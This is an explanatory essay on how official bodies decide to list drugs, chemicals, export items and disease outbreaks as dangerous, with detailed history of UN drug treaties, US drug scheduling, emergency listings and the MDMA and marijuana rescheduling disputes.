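# How designation bodies decide that something is dangerous enough to control

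## What it means to designate something as dangerous

Governments and international organisations keep official lists of things they consider dangerous, such as drugs, chemicals, technologies and disease outbreaks. Once something is listed, a chemist may need a licence to make it, or an exporter may need permission to ship it. A designation is an official decision that something belongs to a controlled category, with legal or practical consequences. A designation body is the committee, agency or assembly that makes the decision or advises on it. Many of these bodies keep several graded lists, called schedules, each with its own controls.

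A scientific finding of danger becomes a designation only when an authority attaches a consequence to it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classifies substances and exposures by whether they can cause cancer. It makes no recommendations about regulation, which it leaves to governments (IARC, 2019).

### Four processes

Under the United Nations drug treaties of 1961 and 1971, WHO evaluates a drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of UN member states, decides whether to schedule it. Many countries also keep their own schedules. In the United States, officials must weigh eight factors that Congress wrote into law in 1970.

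Export-control lists cover goods, software and technology that a company may not send abroad without a licence. Since 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states, has agreed on common lists of arms and of items with both civilian and military uses. Each member applies these lists through its own law. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them in three schedules. States must declare certain activities with these chemicals and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

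The WHO Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the alert for outbreaks that threaten other countries. The Director-General declared one over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda on 17 May 2026, in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Six months later, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 of them fatal, and the Director-General kept the emergency in force, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

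Since 2023, governments have started making comparable decisions about AI models, based on thresholds for the computation used to train a model or for what the model can do.

### The six parts of a designation

Each of these processes has the same six parts. Drug scheduling makes a convenient example because WHO (2010) sets out its procedure in detail.

- A trigger starts the review. A government that belongs to the treaty can notify the UN about a drug, the Commission can ask for a review, or WHO can open one itself. WHO staff also collect data on drugs routinely, so a review need not wait for a government to complain.
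- Criteria fix what the thing must be or do. Under the 1971 treaty a drug qualifies if it can produce dependence and also stimulates or depresses the nervous system enough to disturb, for example, mood, thinking or movement. It can also qualify by causing abuse and ill effects similar to those of a drug already on the schedules. In either case its abuse must amount to a public health and social problem that warrants international control.
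- An evidence standard fixes how firmly someone must show that the criteria hold. The 1971 treaty requires "sufficient evidence" that people abuse the drug or are likely to, and attaches no probability to the phrase. IARC uses the same two words far more precisely. In animal studies, sufficient evidence normally means extra tumours in at least two species, or in at least two independent studies of one species.
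- Advisers and deciders are often different people. A WHO expert committee assesses the drug, the Director-General passes on a recommendation, and the Commission decides. Under the 1971 treaty WHO's assessment settles the medical and scientific questions. The Commission may still weigh legal, economic and social factors, and it can pick a different schedule from the one WHO recommended.
- Consequences follow from the listing, and they vary enormously. The drug treaties bind their members to impose controls. A health emergency leads to temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice under the text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).
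- An exit lets a thing leave the list or move to a less strict one, a step known as delisting. For a drug, WHO's experts repeat the full assessment they would make for a first listing. A government that disagrees with the Commission can also ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to reverse the decision. The recommendations that come with a health emergency, by contrast, expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

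### Hazard and risk

Written criteria often combine hazard and risk, two ideas that people treat as the same in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm. Risk also depends on how likely and how large the harm is in actual use. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* illustrates the difference with a shark in the sea, which is a hazard, and swimming with it, which is a risk. The risk ends when the swimmer gets out of the water, although the shark is still a hazard.

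IARC's cancer classifications are an official example that people often misread. IARC puts an agent in Group 1 if it is carcinogenic to humans, in Group 2A if it probably is and in Group 2B if it possibly is. The groups rank the strength of the evidence, not how much cancer the agent causes. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, although smoking causes far more cancer. Comparing the two would require estimating the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure, and IARC working groups do not carry out that kind of full risk assessment. The title of the series added to the confusion by referring to carcinogenic "risks" until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards".

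Identifying hazards is useful even where the risk looks low, because very many people may be exposed to a small dose, and in many populations nobody knows what the dose is. But a body that controls things on hazard alone will sometimes control things that harm hardly anyone. The 1971 drug treaty has a test for hazard and a test for risk. The first is whether a drug can produce dependence, and the second is whether it is abused, or likely to be, on the scale of a public health problem. A drug that nobody takes or is likely to take could pass the first test and fail the second.

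Absence from a list does not show that something is safe. IARC puts agents it cannot classify in Group 3, and warns that this does not mean they are safe. Often nobody has done the research needed to classify them.

### A simple decision rule

A designation body usually has to act before anyone knows for certain how dangerous a thing is, so it can make two kinds of mistake. It can control a harmless thing, causing a loss F (for false alarm), or leave a dangerous thing uncontrolled, causing a loss M (for miss). Assume for now that correct choices cause no loss.

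| | The thing is dangerous | The thing is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| List it | 0 | F |
| Leave it off | M | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the thing is dangerous. Listing is a mistake only if the thing is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Leaving it off is a mistake only if the thing is dangerous, so the expected cost is p × M. Listing is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

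p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so that F = 1 and M = 9. The threshold is then 1/10, and the body should list anything with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If one of ten things is dangerous, listing all ten produces nine false alarms, for a total loss of 9, while listing none produces one miss, which is also a loss of 9. The policy can therefore be right even though about nine in ten listings close to the threshold will turn out to be unnecessary.

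Controls rarely work perfectly. If a control prevents only half the harm, listing a dangerous thing saves 4.5 instead of 9. Using 4.5 for M raises the threshold to 1/5.5, or about 18%. If the control prevents a tenth of the harm, the threshold is about 53%. A body should therefore be surer of the danger before it imposes a control that does little good, unless the control also imposes little burden, which lowers F.

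Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of ordering a test and derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first in between. A designation body's equivalent of the test is a full review.

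### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule does not account for the time a full review takes. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, an uncontrolled danger does 1 unit a year for nine years (M = 9), and the chance of danger is 30%. Listing at once has an expected harm of 0.7, from the 70% chance of a false alarm. Waiting two years for a review that settles the question has an expected harm of 0.6, so waiting is slightly better. If the review takes three years, the expected harm of waiting rises to 0.9, and listing at once is better. A body can also make an emergency listing, a temporary designation that takes effect before the review is finished. Because the controls end if the review clears the thing, a false alarm does less harm than it would under a permanent listing.

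The rule also adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. If a drug schedule is too strict, patients in pain may go without treatment. If it is too lax, the harm falls on people who become dependent and on their families. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors, while its neighbours benefit from the warning. The treaty drafters considered the harms of both too much control and too little. In the preamble to the 1961 drug treaty, governments recognise that narcotic drugs are indispensable for the relief of pain, and one stated purpose of the health regulations is to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade.

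The assumption that correct choices cause no loss fails for morphine. Morphine is both dangerous and useful, so even a justified control causes some loss to patients. If control causes a loss of F whether or not the thing is dangerous, the threshold becomes F/M. With the numbers above, that is about 11% instead of 10%, or 22% instead of 18% where control prevents half the harm.

The people with the best information for estimating p may have a stake in the answer. A manufacturer often knows its own product better than any regulator, and a government may be the first to know how bad an outbreak on its territory is. IARC lets experts with a conflict of interest contribute what they know, but they may not write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. For drugs, WHO similarly lets industry scientists advise its working groups, but they do not join the expert committee's meeting.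 These rules limit interested parties' influence on the estimate, though the committee may still depend on data those parties produced.

### Political judgement and political capture

How much pain relief a society should give up to prevent one case of addiction depends on values, and no experiment can determine it. The amount of danger people are willing to accept also depends on values. *Food Risks vs. Hazards*, a brief from the Institute of Food Science and Technology, states that zero risk is unattainable, and international food safety agreements refer instead to an "appropriate level of protection". Governments have a fair claim to choose that level. The 1971 treaty allows the Commission on Narcotic Drugs to depart from a WHO recommendation because of its economic or social effects. Scientists may think such a decision unwise, but it is a legitimate political judgement about acceptable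 risk.

Political capture occurs when a government, agency or industry steers a designation for reasons outside the stated criteria. Whether an act counts as capture therefore depends on the criteria. If delegates may weigh economic effects, arguing openly about lost exports is part of the process. If the criteria cover only toxicity, a government that blocks a listing to protect an exporter has captured the decision. Pressing advisers to report a lower probability of danger than they believe is capture under any criteria, because it corrupts the evidence everyone else relies on.

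The academic literature on regulatory capture mostly concerns industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that other interests, such as labour unions, can do the same. An account of capture in designation also needs to include governments, because their delegates sit on many of the bodies that decide.

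Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest. They should also show that the special interest acted deliberately, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that somebody gained is not enough, because almost any regulation benefits some people. Their cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. Olney predicted that the Commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it is evidence only of what Olney expected.

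Capture comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefit of a regulation but the public is still better off with it than without it, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new one. Evidence that someone has influenced a list is therefore not automatically a reason to abolish the list.

The 1971 drug treaty shows how hard the standard is to meet. An introduction to the *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971) in an online legal collection describes its controls as considerably weaker than those of the 1961 treaty, and attributes this largely to a strong pharmaceutical lobby. The companies had a motive, but proving capture would require showing what the lobbyists did and which provisions changed as a result. There was also a legitimate reason for lighter controls, which the governments put in the preamble.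 Many of these drugs were medicines, and patients needed access to them.

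## 1961 to 1971: written criteria for controlling drugs

Two UN treaties and one US law, written between 1961 and 1971, still govern how the UN and the United States decide whether to control a drug. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) mainly covers drugs such as opium, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) covers others, including amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillisers. The US law is the Controlled Substances Act (1970). All three divide the work between medical experts and officials responsible for wider policy, but not in the same way.

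### From notification to vote

In the UN system, the medical experts sit on WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, which dates from 1948. The Director-General chooses its members from fields such as pharmacology, medicine and epidemiology. After the committee, a drug goes to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where delegates from 53 member states represent their governments.

1. Notification. A government writes to the UN Secretary-General with its evidence, and the Secretary-General passes the letter to other governments, the Commission and WHO. Under the 1961 treaty, the Commission can tell governments to control a new drug provisionally while WHO studies it.
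2. Pre-review. When WHO staff or a committee member proposes a drug, the committee first decides whether there is enough information to justify a full review. It cannot recommend controls at this stage. A drug skips pre-review if a government has notified the UN about it or the Commission has asked for a review. It also does so if WHO learns that people are making it secretly, that it is especially dangerous and that no country recognises a medical use for it.
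3. Critical review. WHO staff send a questionnaire to health ministries and compile a dossier under 19 headings, which include toxicity, medical use and smuggling. Two experts from WHO's advisory panels review the dossier and assess the strength of its evidence. Committee members receive it at least thirty days before they meet, and companies can ask to present their own data just before the meeting.
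4. Recommendation. The committee advises the Director-General, who sends WHO's recommendation to the UN. If the committee cannot reach a view, it asks for another critical review.
5. Vote. The Commission decides whether to change the schedules.

WHO advises the committee to meet at least every second year, so a drug that misses one meeting could wait two years for the next. Once the Commission has voted, a decision under the 1961 treaty takes effect in each country as soon as the notice arrives. A government that objects has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, and the decision stays in force in the meantime.

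Under the 1961 treaty, a simple majority of the Commission members voting can change a schedule, as happened with cannabis in 2020. Article 17 of the 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the 53 members cast 30 votes for a listing and 15 against, with 8 abstentions, it would pass under the 1961 treaty but fail under the 1971 treaty.

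The Commission also has more freedom to depart from WHO's advice under the 1971 treaty than under the 1961 treaty. Under the 1961 treaty, it must accept or refuse a recommendation as a whole, except that it may choose Schedule I alone when WHO recommends both Schedule I and the stricter Schedule IV. It should in principle accept WHO's scientific findings, so a refusal should rest on other grounds, such as administrative or social ones. The 1971 treaty lets the Commission choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommends, though it also makes a majority harder to reach.

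According to WHO (2007), the Commission cannot control a drug under either treaty if WHO has not evaluated it. Under the 1961 treaty, WHO can block a listing by declining to recommend it, but it cannot force one.

### Similarity and dependence

Under the 1961 treaty, WHO compares a new drug with drugs already on the list. The drug qualifies if it is liable to similar abuse and produces similar ill effects. A substance also qualifies if it is "convertible", meaning that a clandestine manufacturer could easily and profitably turn it into a listed drug. WHO does not have to show that people already abuse it.

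The similarity test suits a new opioid that acts much like morphine, because regulators can control it without waiting for people to die. But the test depends on the existing list being right. If an early listing was too strict, later listings of similar drugs may be too strict as well.

Medical value plays only a small part in the 1961 criteria. It matters for Schedule IV, which covers Schedule I drugs that are particularly liable to be abused and to cause ill effects, and that have no substantial medical advantage over other drugs. Schedule IV is the strictest list in the 1961 treaty but the mildest in the 1971 treaty.

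Governments agreed at the start that the 1961 treaty did not apply to amphetamines, barbiturates and tranquillisers, although they recognised that these drugs resembled cocaine and morphine in some respects. The drugs therefore come only under the 1971 treaty. WHO's committee still tests every new drug against the 1961 treaty first, and turns to the 1971 treaty only if the drug does not meet the 1961 criteria.

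The 1971 treaty starts from dependence, and similarity to a listed drug is only a fallback for drugs that do not cause it. WHO must also report how serious the public health problem is and how useful the drug is in medicine. In 1970 its experts had already drawn up a guide for weighing the two:

| Schedule (1971 treaty) | Risk to public health from abuse | Usefulness in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| I | Especially serious | Very limited, if any |
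| II | Substantial | Little to moderate |
| III | Substantial | Moderate to great |
| IV | Smaller but still significant | Little to great |

Schedules II and III have the same level of risk, so a more useful medicine gets lighter controls than a less useful one that is equally dangerous. This accounts for the harm that controls do to patients. But a drug with substantial risk and moderate usefulness fits both schedules. When a drug only partly fits a schedule, the committee should give more weight to the risk of abuse. It may recommend Schedule I only if the drug fully meets both of that schedule's conditions.

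The problem must also warrant international control. A drug that causes trouble in only one country can meet this requirement if the lack of controls elsewhere undermines that country's efforts to control it.

### The five US schedules

Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, describes separate US laws for opiates and cocaine (1914), marijuana (1937), and stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens (1965). In 1970, the Controlled Substances Act replaced them with a single system of five schedules. Congress exempted alcohol and tobacco.

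| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, psilocybin |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Severe dependence | Fentanyl, cocaine |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Low to moderate physical or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
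| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Diazepam (Valium) |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Some cough syrups with codeine |

Schedule I requires three findings: the drug has a high potential for abuse, it has no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and it is not accepted as safe even under medical supervision. Schedule I drugs can be legally supplied only for authorised research. Researchers need a special registration and extra security, and they often face long delays. A drug's schedule also affects punishment. Where no mandatory minimum sentence applies, the basic maximum for trafficking is twenty years for Schedules I and II, ten for Schedule III, five for Schedule IV and one for Schedule V.

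The table has no row for a drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that runs the system, puts such a drug in Schedule I if it warrants control at all. The lack of an accepted medical use can therefore outweigh the finding on abuse in practice. Opponents of the DEA's decisions have challenged the agency in court since the 1980s over what counts as an accepted use.

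### Eight factors without weights

Officials must also consider eight factors, which are in the U.S. Code's *Authority to Control; Standards and Schedules* (2018). Marijuana shows how they work. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) evaluated it in 2023, and Kreit gives many of the department's figures. Sorted by factor, the evidence looks like this:

1. Actual or relative potential for abuse. Many people take marijuana without medical advice, but HHS found that the vast majority do so without dangerous outcomes.
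2. Scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect. Its main active ingredient, THC, alters mood and perception.
3. The state of scientific knowledge about it. There is some evidence of medical uses, but the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain.
4. Its history and current pattern of abuse. It has been the most widely used illegal drug in the country for decades.
5. The scope, duration and significance of abuse. Fewer people use it than alcohol, but far more use it than any other scheduled drug of abuse.
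6. Risk to public health. For every 100,000 people who had used the drug in the past year, there were 1,529 emergency department visits for marijuana, 7,119 for cocaine and 46,281 for heroin.
7. Psychic or physiological dependence liability. About 30% of past-year nonmedical users met at least two of the eleven criteria for a substance use disorder. The figure was also 30% for cocaine, and 81% for heroin.
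8. Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance, meaning a chemical that a manufacturer turns directly into one. It is not.

The number of users is a reason for strict control, but the rate of emergency visits is a reason for lighter control. Marijuana's dependence figure is level with that of cocaine, a Schedule II drug, and far below heroin's. Congress did not specify how much each factor should count, so two careful officials could read the same list and choose different schedules.

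The government has reached different conclusions about marijuana. In 2016 the DEA, following advice from HHS, found that marijuana had a high potential for abuse, largely because so many people used it. The agency also cited 455,668 emergency visits involving marijuana in 2011, compared with 258,482 involving heroin. In 2023 HHS divided the number of visits by the number of users, and marijuana's rate was far lower than heroin's. Kreit rightly objects that the raw totals don't measure how risky each drug is for a person who takes it. But the totals matter to hospitals and to anyone asking how much harm a drug does to the whole country, and Congress did not say which measure to use.

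HHS recommended Schedule III for marijuana, and even that is hard to derive from its figures. Benzodiazepines, sedatives that include Valium, are in the less strict Schedule IV, yet they led to 73 hospitalisations per 100,000 users, compared with 11 for marijuana. HHS acknowledged that the ranking of harms often does not match the schedules. Kreit suggests that the number of marijuana users may have led HHS to recommend a stricter schedule.

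### The meaning of "potential for abuse"

Under the Act, a drug must have some potential for abuse before the government can control it, and the degree of that potential helps determine its schedule. Congress did not define potential for abuse or its degrees.

For the minimum level, officials have a workable guide in a rule from 1966, which a House committee repeated when Congress was writing the Act. Any of four things is enough:

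- People take the drug in amounts that endanger themselves or others.
- Significant quantities leak out of legitimate supply.
- People take it on their own initiative instead of on medical advice.
- It acts so much like a listed drug that similar abuse is likely.

The third item does not require that anyone be harmed, so it can make a drug's popularity look like proof of danger. Courts have limited this effect by holding that isolated or occasional nonmedical use is not enough.

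No such guide exists for the degree of potential for abuse. The 1966 rule only had to separate drugs that needed control from drugs that did not, so it was not designed to rank them. In 1975 William Vodra, a former DEA lawyer who was the main author of its regulations, listed some of the questions that Congress had left open, such as whether damage to an organ is worse than psychological harm, and whether a truck driver's use of stimulants is less serious than a teenager's use of drugs at weekends. According to Kreit, the DEA has never answered such questions or explained what separates one level of potential from the next. The agency maintains that no single test can capture something so complex. That is a fair point about the science, but the agency could still explain how it weighs different kinds of evidence.

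### From petition to rule

The Act gives the Attorney General the power to schedule drugs, which the Attorney General has delegated to the DEA since 1973. Anyone with an interest, including a member of the public, can petition the agency to add, move or remove a drug. Before it starts making a rule, the DEA must ask HHS for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, usually leads the evaluation and consults the National Institute on Drug Abuse. HHS then recommends whether to control the drug and in which schedule.

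If the process continues, the DEA does its own eight-factor analysis and publishes a proposed rule. Interested parties can then ask for a trial-like hearing, where an administrative law judge within the agency takes evidence and recommends a decision. The head of the DEA can reject that recommendation. The losing side can go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The process can take decades. Campaigners filed the first petition to move marijuana to a different schedule in 1972, and the case ended in 1994.

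The Attorney General can avoid the full procedure by making an emergency listing, or by skipping the HHS evaluation when a treaty requires the United States to control a drug. A federal appeals court held in 1977 that the treaty exception covers only the minimum controls the treaty requires, and that anything stricter needs the usual medical findings.

### Which health findings bind the DEA

The Nixon administration's first draft of the Act gave the Attorney General sole authority over scheduling. Under the bill the Senate passed, the Attorney General had to ask for the health department's advice but could ignore it. Doctors and researchers objected. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Marks (2025) quotes Representative Paul Rogers telling the House that medical decisions "were not in the competency of" the Justice Department. The final text made the health department's recommendations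 binding on scientific and medical matters.

HHS must consider factors 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 in full. These cover the drug's effects, the state of the science, public health, dependence and precursors. For the factors about abuse (1, 4 and 5), it considers only the scientific and medical aspects. The law therefore leaves the DEA some discretion in judging facts about trafficking and patterns of use.

HHS has an undisputed veto. If it recommends against controlling a drug, the DEA cannot control it. HHS used this veto on TFMPP, a drug sold as a substitute for ecstasy. The DEA listed TFMPP temporarily in 2002 and wanted to make the listing permanent, but HHS advised against it and the controls lapsed.

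When HHS recommends control but the DEA prefers another schedule, the agencies disagree about how long HHS's scientific findings bind the DEA. HHS says they are binding until the final decision. The DEA says they are binding only until it publishes a proposed rule, and it claims "final authority" over scheduling, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Consequences of Rescheduling Marijuana* (2024) notes.

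In *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (April 2024), Justice Department lawyers largely agreed with the DEA about when HHS's scientific findings stop being binding. They concluded that the findings bind the DEA only until formal rulemaking begins, but that the DEA must still give them significant deference after that and may not restart the assessment. They also concluded that HHS's answer on whether credible science supports a treatment binds the DEA before formal rulemaking begins, because the question is medical, but that its answer on whether the drug has an "accepted medical use" is never binding, because that is partly a legal question. No court has settled the matter.

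### The argument that authority has drifted

Marks argues that the DEA has taken over scientific decisions that Congress gave to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In this account, HHS often fails to do its own analysis, the DEA does it instead, and for decades courts deferred to the DEA's reading of undefined terms. The clearest example is MDMA (ecstasy) in the 1980s, when a federal appeals court found that HHS had "simply rubber-stamped" the DEA's eight-factor analysis without consulting the FDA's expert panel. The court treated this as at most a harmless error. Courts have had less reason to defer since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the general rule that they should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

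Marks also describes a system that tightens controls more readily than it loosens them. The DEA has accepted anecdotes as evidence that people abuse a drug, but dismissed patients' anecdotes of medical benefit. Marks counts 487 additions to the schedules and 16 moves to a stricter schedule by the end of 2024, compared with 10 moves to a less strict schedule and 19 removals. Strict controls also make research harder, so scientists struggle to produce the evidence that would justify relaxing those controls.

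The counts are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because chemists keep inventing drugs and even a fair agency would add many more than it removed. The double standard for anecdotes is better evidence, although some asymmetry is defensible if missing a dangerous drug is much worse than controlling a harmless one.

The health department seems to have deferred to the Justice Department from the beginning, so "drift" may also be the wrong word. Through 1972 it had not refused any Justice Department request to control a drug, and a 1975 handbook on the Act, which Kreit cites, called the health department's binding role a "hollow concession". This suggests that a clearer statute would not be enough to make the health department independent.

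HHS can act independently of the DEA. In 2016 the DEA announced plans to put the active ingredients of kratom, a plant from Southeast Asia, in Schedule I, and HHS agreed. In 2018 the Assistant Secretary for Health reversed that position and blocked the listing. Millions of Americans reportedly used kratom, often in place of opioids, and the Assistant Secretary warned that a ban could leave some in severe pain and push others towards heroin or fentanyl. Under this reading, factor 6 covers harm caused by controlling a drug as well as harm caused by the drug itself.

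Marks presents the case as a model of how HHS should use its power. But the FDA had supported control, and HHS reversed its position after a new president took office. If HHS's view always bound the DEA, whoever led HHS would gain a lot of power over scheduling and might not always follow the department's own scientists.

### The case for the DEA's role

The strongest argument for the DEA comes from its 2011 decision on carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant. HHS had recommended Schedule IV, and a manufacturer presented scientific evidence against the listing at the hearing. The administrative law judge heard the evidence but ruled that nobody could reopen HHS's findings at the hearing. The company complained that this made the hearing largely pointless, and the head of the DEA agreed. Congress had required a hearing on the record, and US administrative law requires an agency to consider the whole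 record before it decides. The DEA considered the company's evidence and still put the drug in Schedule IV.

This argument rests on fairness and does not depend on the DEA knowing more about medicine than HHS. Anyone affected by a listing should be able to challenge the science behind it, and the Act allows this only at a hearing the DEA runs. The DEA also has relevant knowledge, since its investigators see how drugs are diverted from pharmacies and what dealers sell.

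Marks replies that HHS makes its recommendations for use in rulemaking, so if its findings stopped being binding when rulemaking began, they would hardly constrain the DEA. Congress could also have chosen weaker wording, as it did in a law on hydroelectric licences that told the energy regulator to give other agencies' recommendations "due weight", but it used the word "binding" in the drug law.

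Marks's reading of that word is better, but the proposed remedy would leave companies and patients with no effective way to contest a mistake by HHS. Congress could fix this by moving the hearing on scientific questions to HHS, which has the expertise and would then have to answer its critics.

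## 1984 to 1994: emergency drug bans and review by the courts

A full review under the Controlled Substances Act could take years. In the early 1980s, chemists could much more quickly make a "designer drug" by slightly altering the molecule of a controlled drug. The new drug acted like the original but was not on any schedule, so police could do little about its sale until the review ended. Congress responded with a 1984 law that allowed temporary listings before the full review and a 1986 law that extended controls to unlisted close chemical relatives of listed drugs.

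### Emergency listing

The Attorney General, and in practice the DEA, may make an emergency listing if it is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, written for a 1991 Supreme Court case, explains the procedure. Officials weigh three of the usual eight factors: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. They then publish a notice and wait 30 days, during which HHS can comment but cannot veto the listing as it could a permanent one. The DEA cannot use this power on a medicine that the FDA has approved.

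An emergency listing can only go in Schedule I, according to a DEA notice in the Federal Register. Officials who are unsure how dangerous a drug is therefore cannot start with lighter controls. The main safeguard is the time limit, which under the 1984 law was one year, plus six months if the DEA had started work on a permanent listing and chose to extend. Congress has since doubled both periods, to two years and one year. The DEA (2017) cites the longer extension in a notice about drugs related to fentanyl.

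The DEA used almost all of the eighteen months allowed for temporary controls before it permanently listed a stimulant called Euphoria. It proposed an emergency listing in August 1987, and the listing took effect that October. A year later the agency used its six-month extension, and it made the listing permanent on 13 April 1989, two days before the temporary controls would have run out.

In January 1989, while those controls were in force, federal agents found a Euphoria laboratory in the bedroom of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby in New Jersey. A jury convicted the couple, and they received prison sentences of 42 and 27 months. They argued that only Congress could decide what was a crime. In *Daniel Touby v. the United States*, their lawyer told the Supreme Court that the law gave the Attorney General "unchecked power". One appeals court had upheld the emergency power, but the Tenth Circuit had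 found it unconstitutional in *United States v. Robert Widdowson*. The Supreme Court upheld the power in 1991.

Nobody can appeal directly against an emergency listing until the permanent process ends. The appeals court in the Touby case thought a defendant might still challenge the listing at a criminal trial. That would be of little use to a researcher or a company, because they would have to break the law first.

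### The analogue law

Emergency listing deals with drugs one at a time, but the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers any substance whose chemical structure and effect on the nervous system are substantially similar to those of a drug in Schedule I or II. If someone intends the substance for human consumption, the controls and penalties for a listed drug apply. The DEA does not have to name the substance first or hold a hearing. The Act exempts drugs that the FDA has approved or cleared for research.

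Banning drugs that are "substantially similar" to scheduled ones removes the chemists' head start, but it makes the law harder to follow. A chemist can check whether a drug is on a schedule but can't look up whether two molecules are substantially similar, and a court may settle that question only after an arrest. A class listing, which covers a described family of drugs, gives more warning because a chemist can compare a new molecule with the published description.

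### MDMA from proposal to final listing

In the early 1980s some psychiatrists were using MDMA (ecstasy) in therapy, and others were taking it for pleasure. The DEA drafted a recommendation to place the drug in Schedule I in January 1984, and HHS later approved the draft, correcting only typographical errors.

When the DEA published its proposal in July 1984, several psychiatrists and researchers asked for a hearing. One was Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA as a treatment. The chronology of later events comes largely from MAPS's *Documents from the DEA Scheduling Hearing of MDMA, 1984-1988*, an archive kept by a group that promotes psychedelic research.

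- May 1985: with the hearing under way, the DEA announced an emergency listing, which took effect on 1 July.
- May 1986: after hearing 33 witnesses, administrative law judge Francis Young found that MDMA met none of the three requirements for Schedule I. Young recommended Schedule III.
- October 1986: the head of the DEA, John Lawn, overruled Young and put MDMA in Schedule I.
- July 1987: a federal appeals court ruled that the emergency listing had been invalid.
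- September 1987: another appeals court threw out the permanent listing.
- January 1988: the DEA removed MDMA from Schedule I.
- February 1988: the DEA published a new rule putting it back.

The emergency listing failed because the Attorney General had given the DEA the power to schedule drugs in 1973, eleven years before emergency listing existed. In *U.S. v. Spain* (1987), the Tenth Circuit overturned a conviction because it ruled that the old order did not cover the new power. A dissenting judge in a similar case, *United States v. William Waldo Emerson*, called that reading of the order "strained and unreasonable", since Congress had added emergency listing to the same Act. The Attorney General signed a new order that month, so later emergency listings did not have this defect.

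The permanent listing failed for a more important reason, Lawn's view that a drug had an "accepted medical use" only if the FDA had approved it for sale. Lester Grinspoon challenged this rule, and in *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987) the First Circuit agreed that FDA approval shows a medical use but rejected the idea that the lack of approval disproves one. The FDA can refuse a drug because its label is misleading or its patent information is incomplete. A company may also never apply, and nobody had much reason to pay for an application for MDMA, which Grinspoon said no one could patent. Lawn's rule would also have made much of the hearing pointless, because the FDA's records would have settled two of the three requirements before any witness spoke.

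Grinspoon won the case, but the DEA reached the same result five months later with a new definition of medical use. The legal confusion continued into 1993, when a federal court in the Middle District of Florida was still considering in *United States v. Franz* whether prosecutors could treat MDMA as an analogue.

DPA and MAPS, two groups that campaign for looser drug laws, report that the DEA overruled its own judges in three of five cases. The groups chose the cases, so the count does not show how often the DEA does this. *Why MDMA Should Not Have Been Made Illegal* argues that publicity from the hearings expanded the recreational market and that the ban did little to deter use. If the publicity did expand the market, open hearings have a drawback that quiet emergency listings avoid, but MDMA use was already growing before the hearings began.

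### The marijuana petition, 1972 to 1994

Congress itself put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. Two years later, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned to move it to a less strict schedule. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sent the case back to the government four times before ruling against the petitioners.

The main hearing took place in 1987 and 1988, again before Francis Young. Patients and doctors testified that marijuana relieved nausea from chemotherapy, helped with glaucoma and eased muscle spasms in multiple sclerosis. Young found that a "respectable minority" of American doctors accepted these uses, and recommended placing marijuana in Schedule II. In December 1989 Lawn called that standard "preposterous" and rejected the recommendation. He relied on the definition the DEA had written for MDMA, which listed eight characteristics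 of an accepted medicine.

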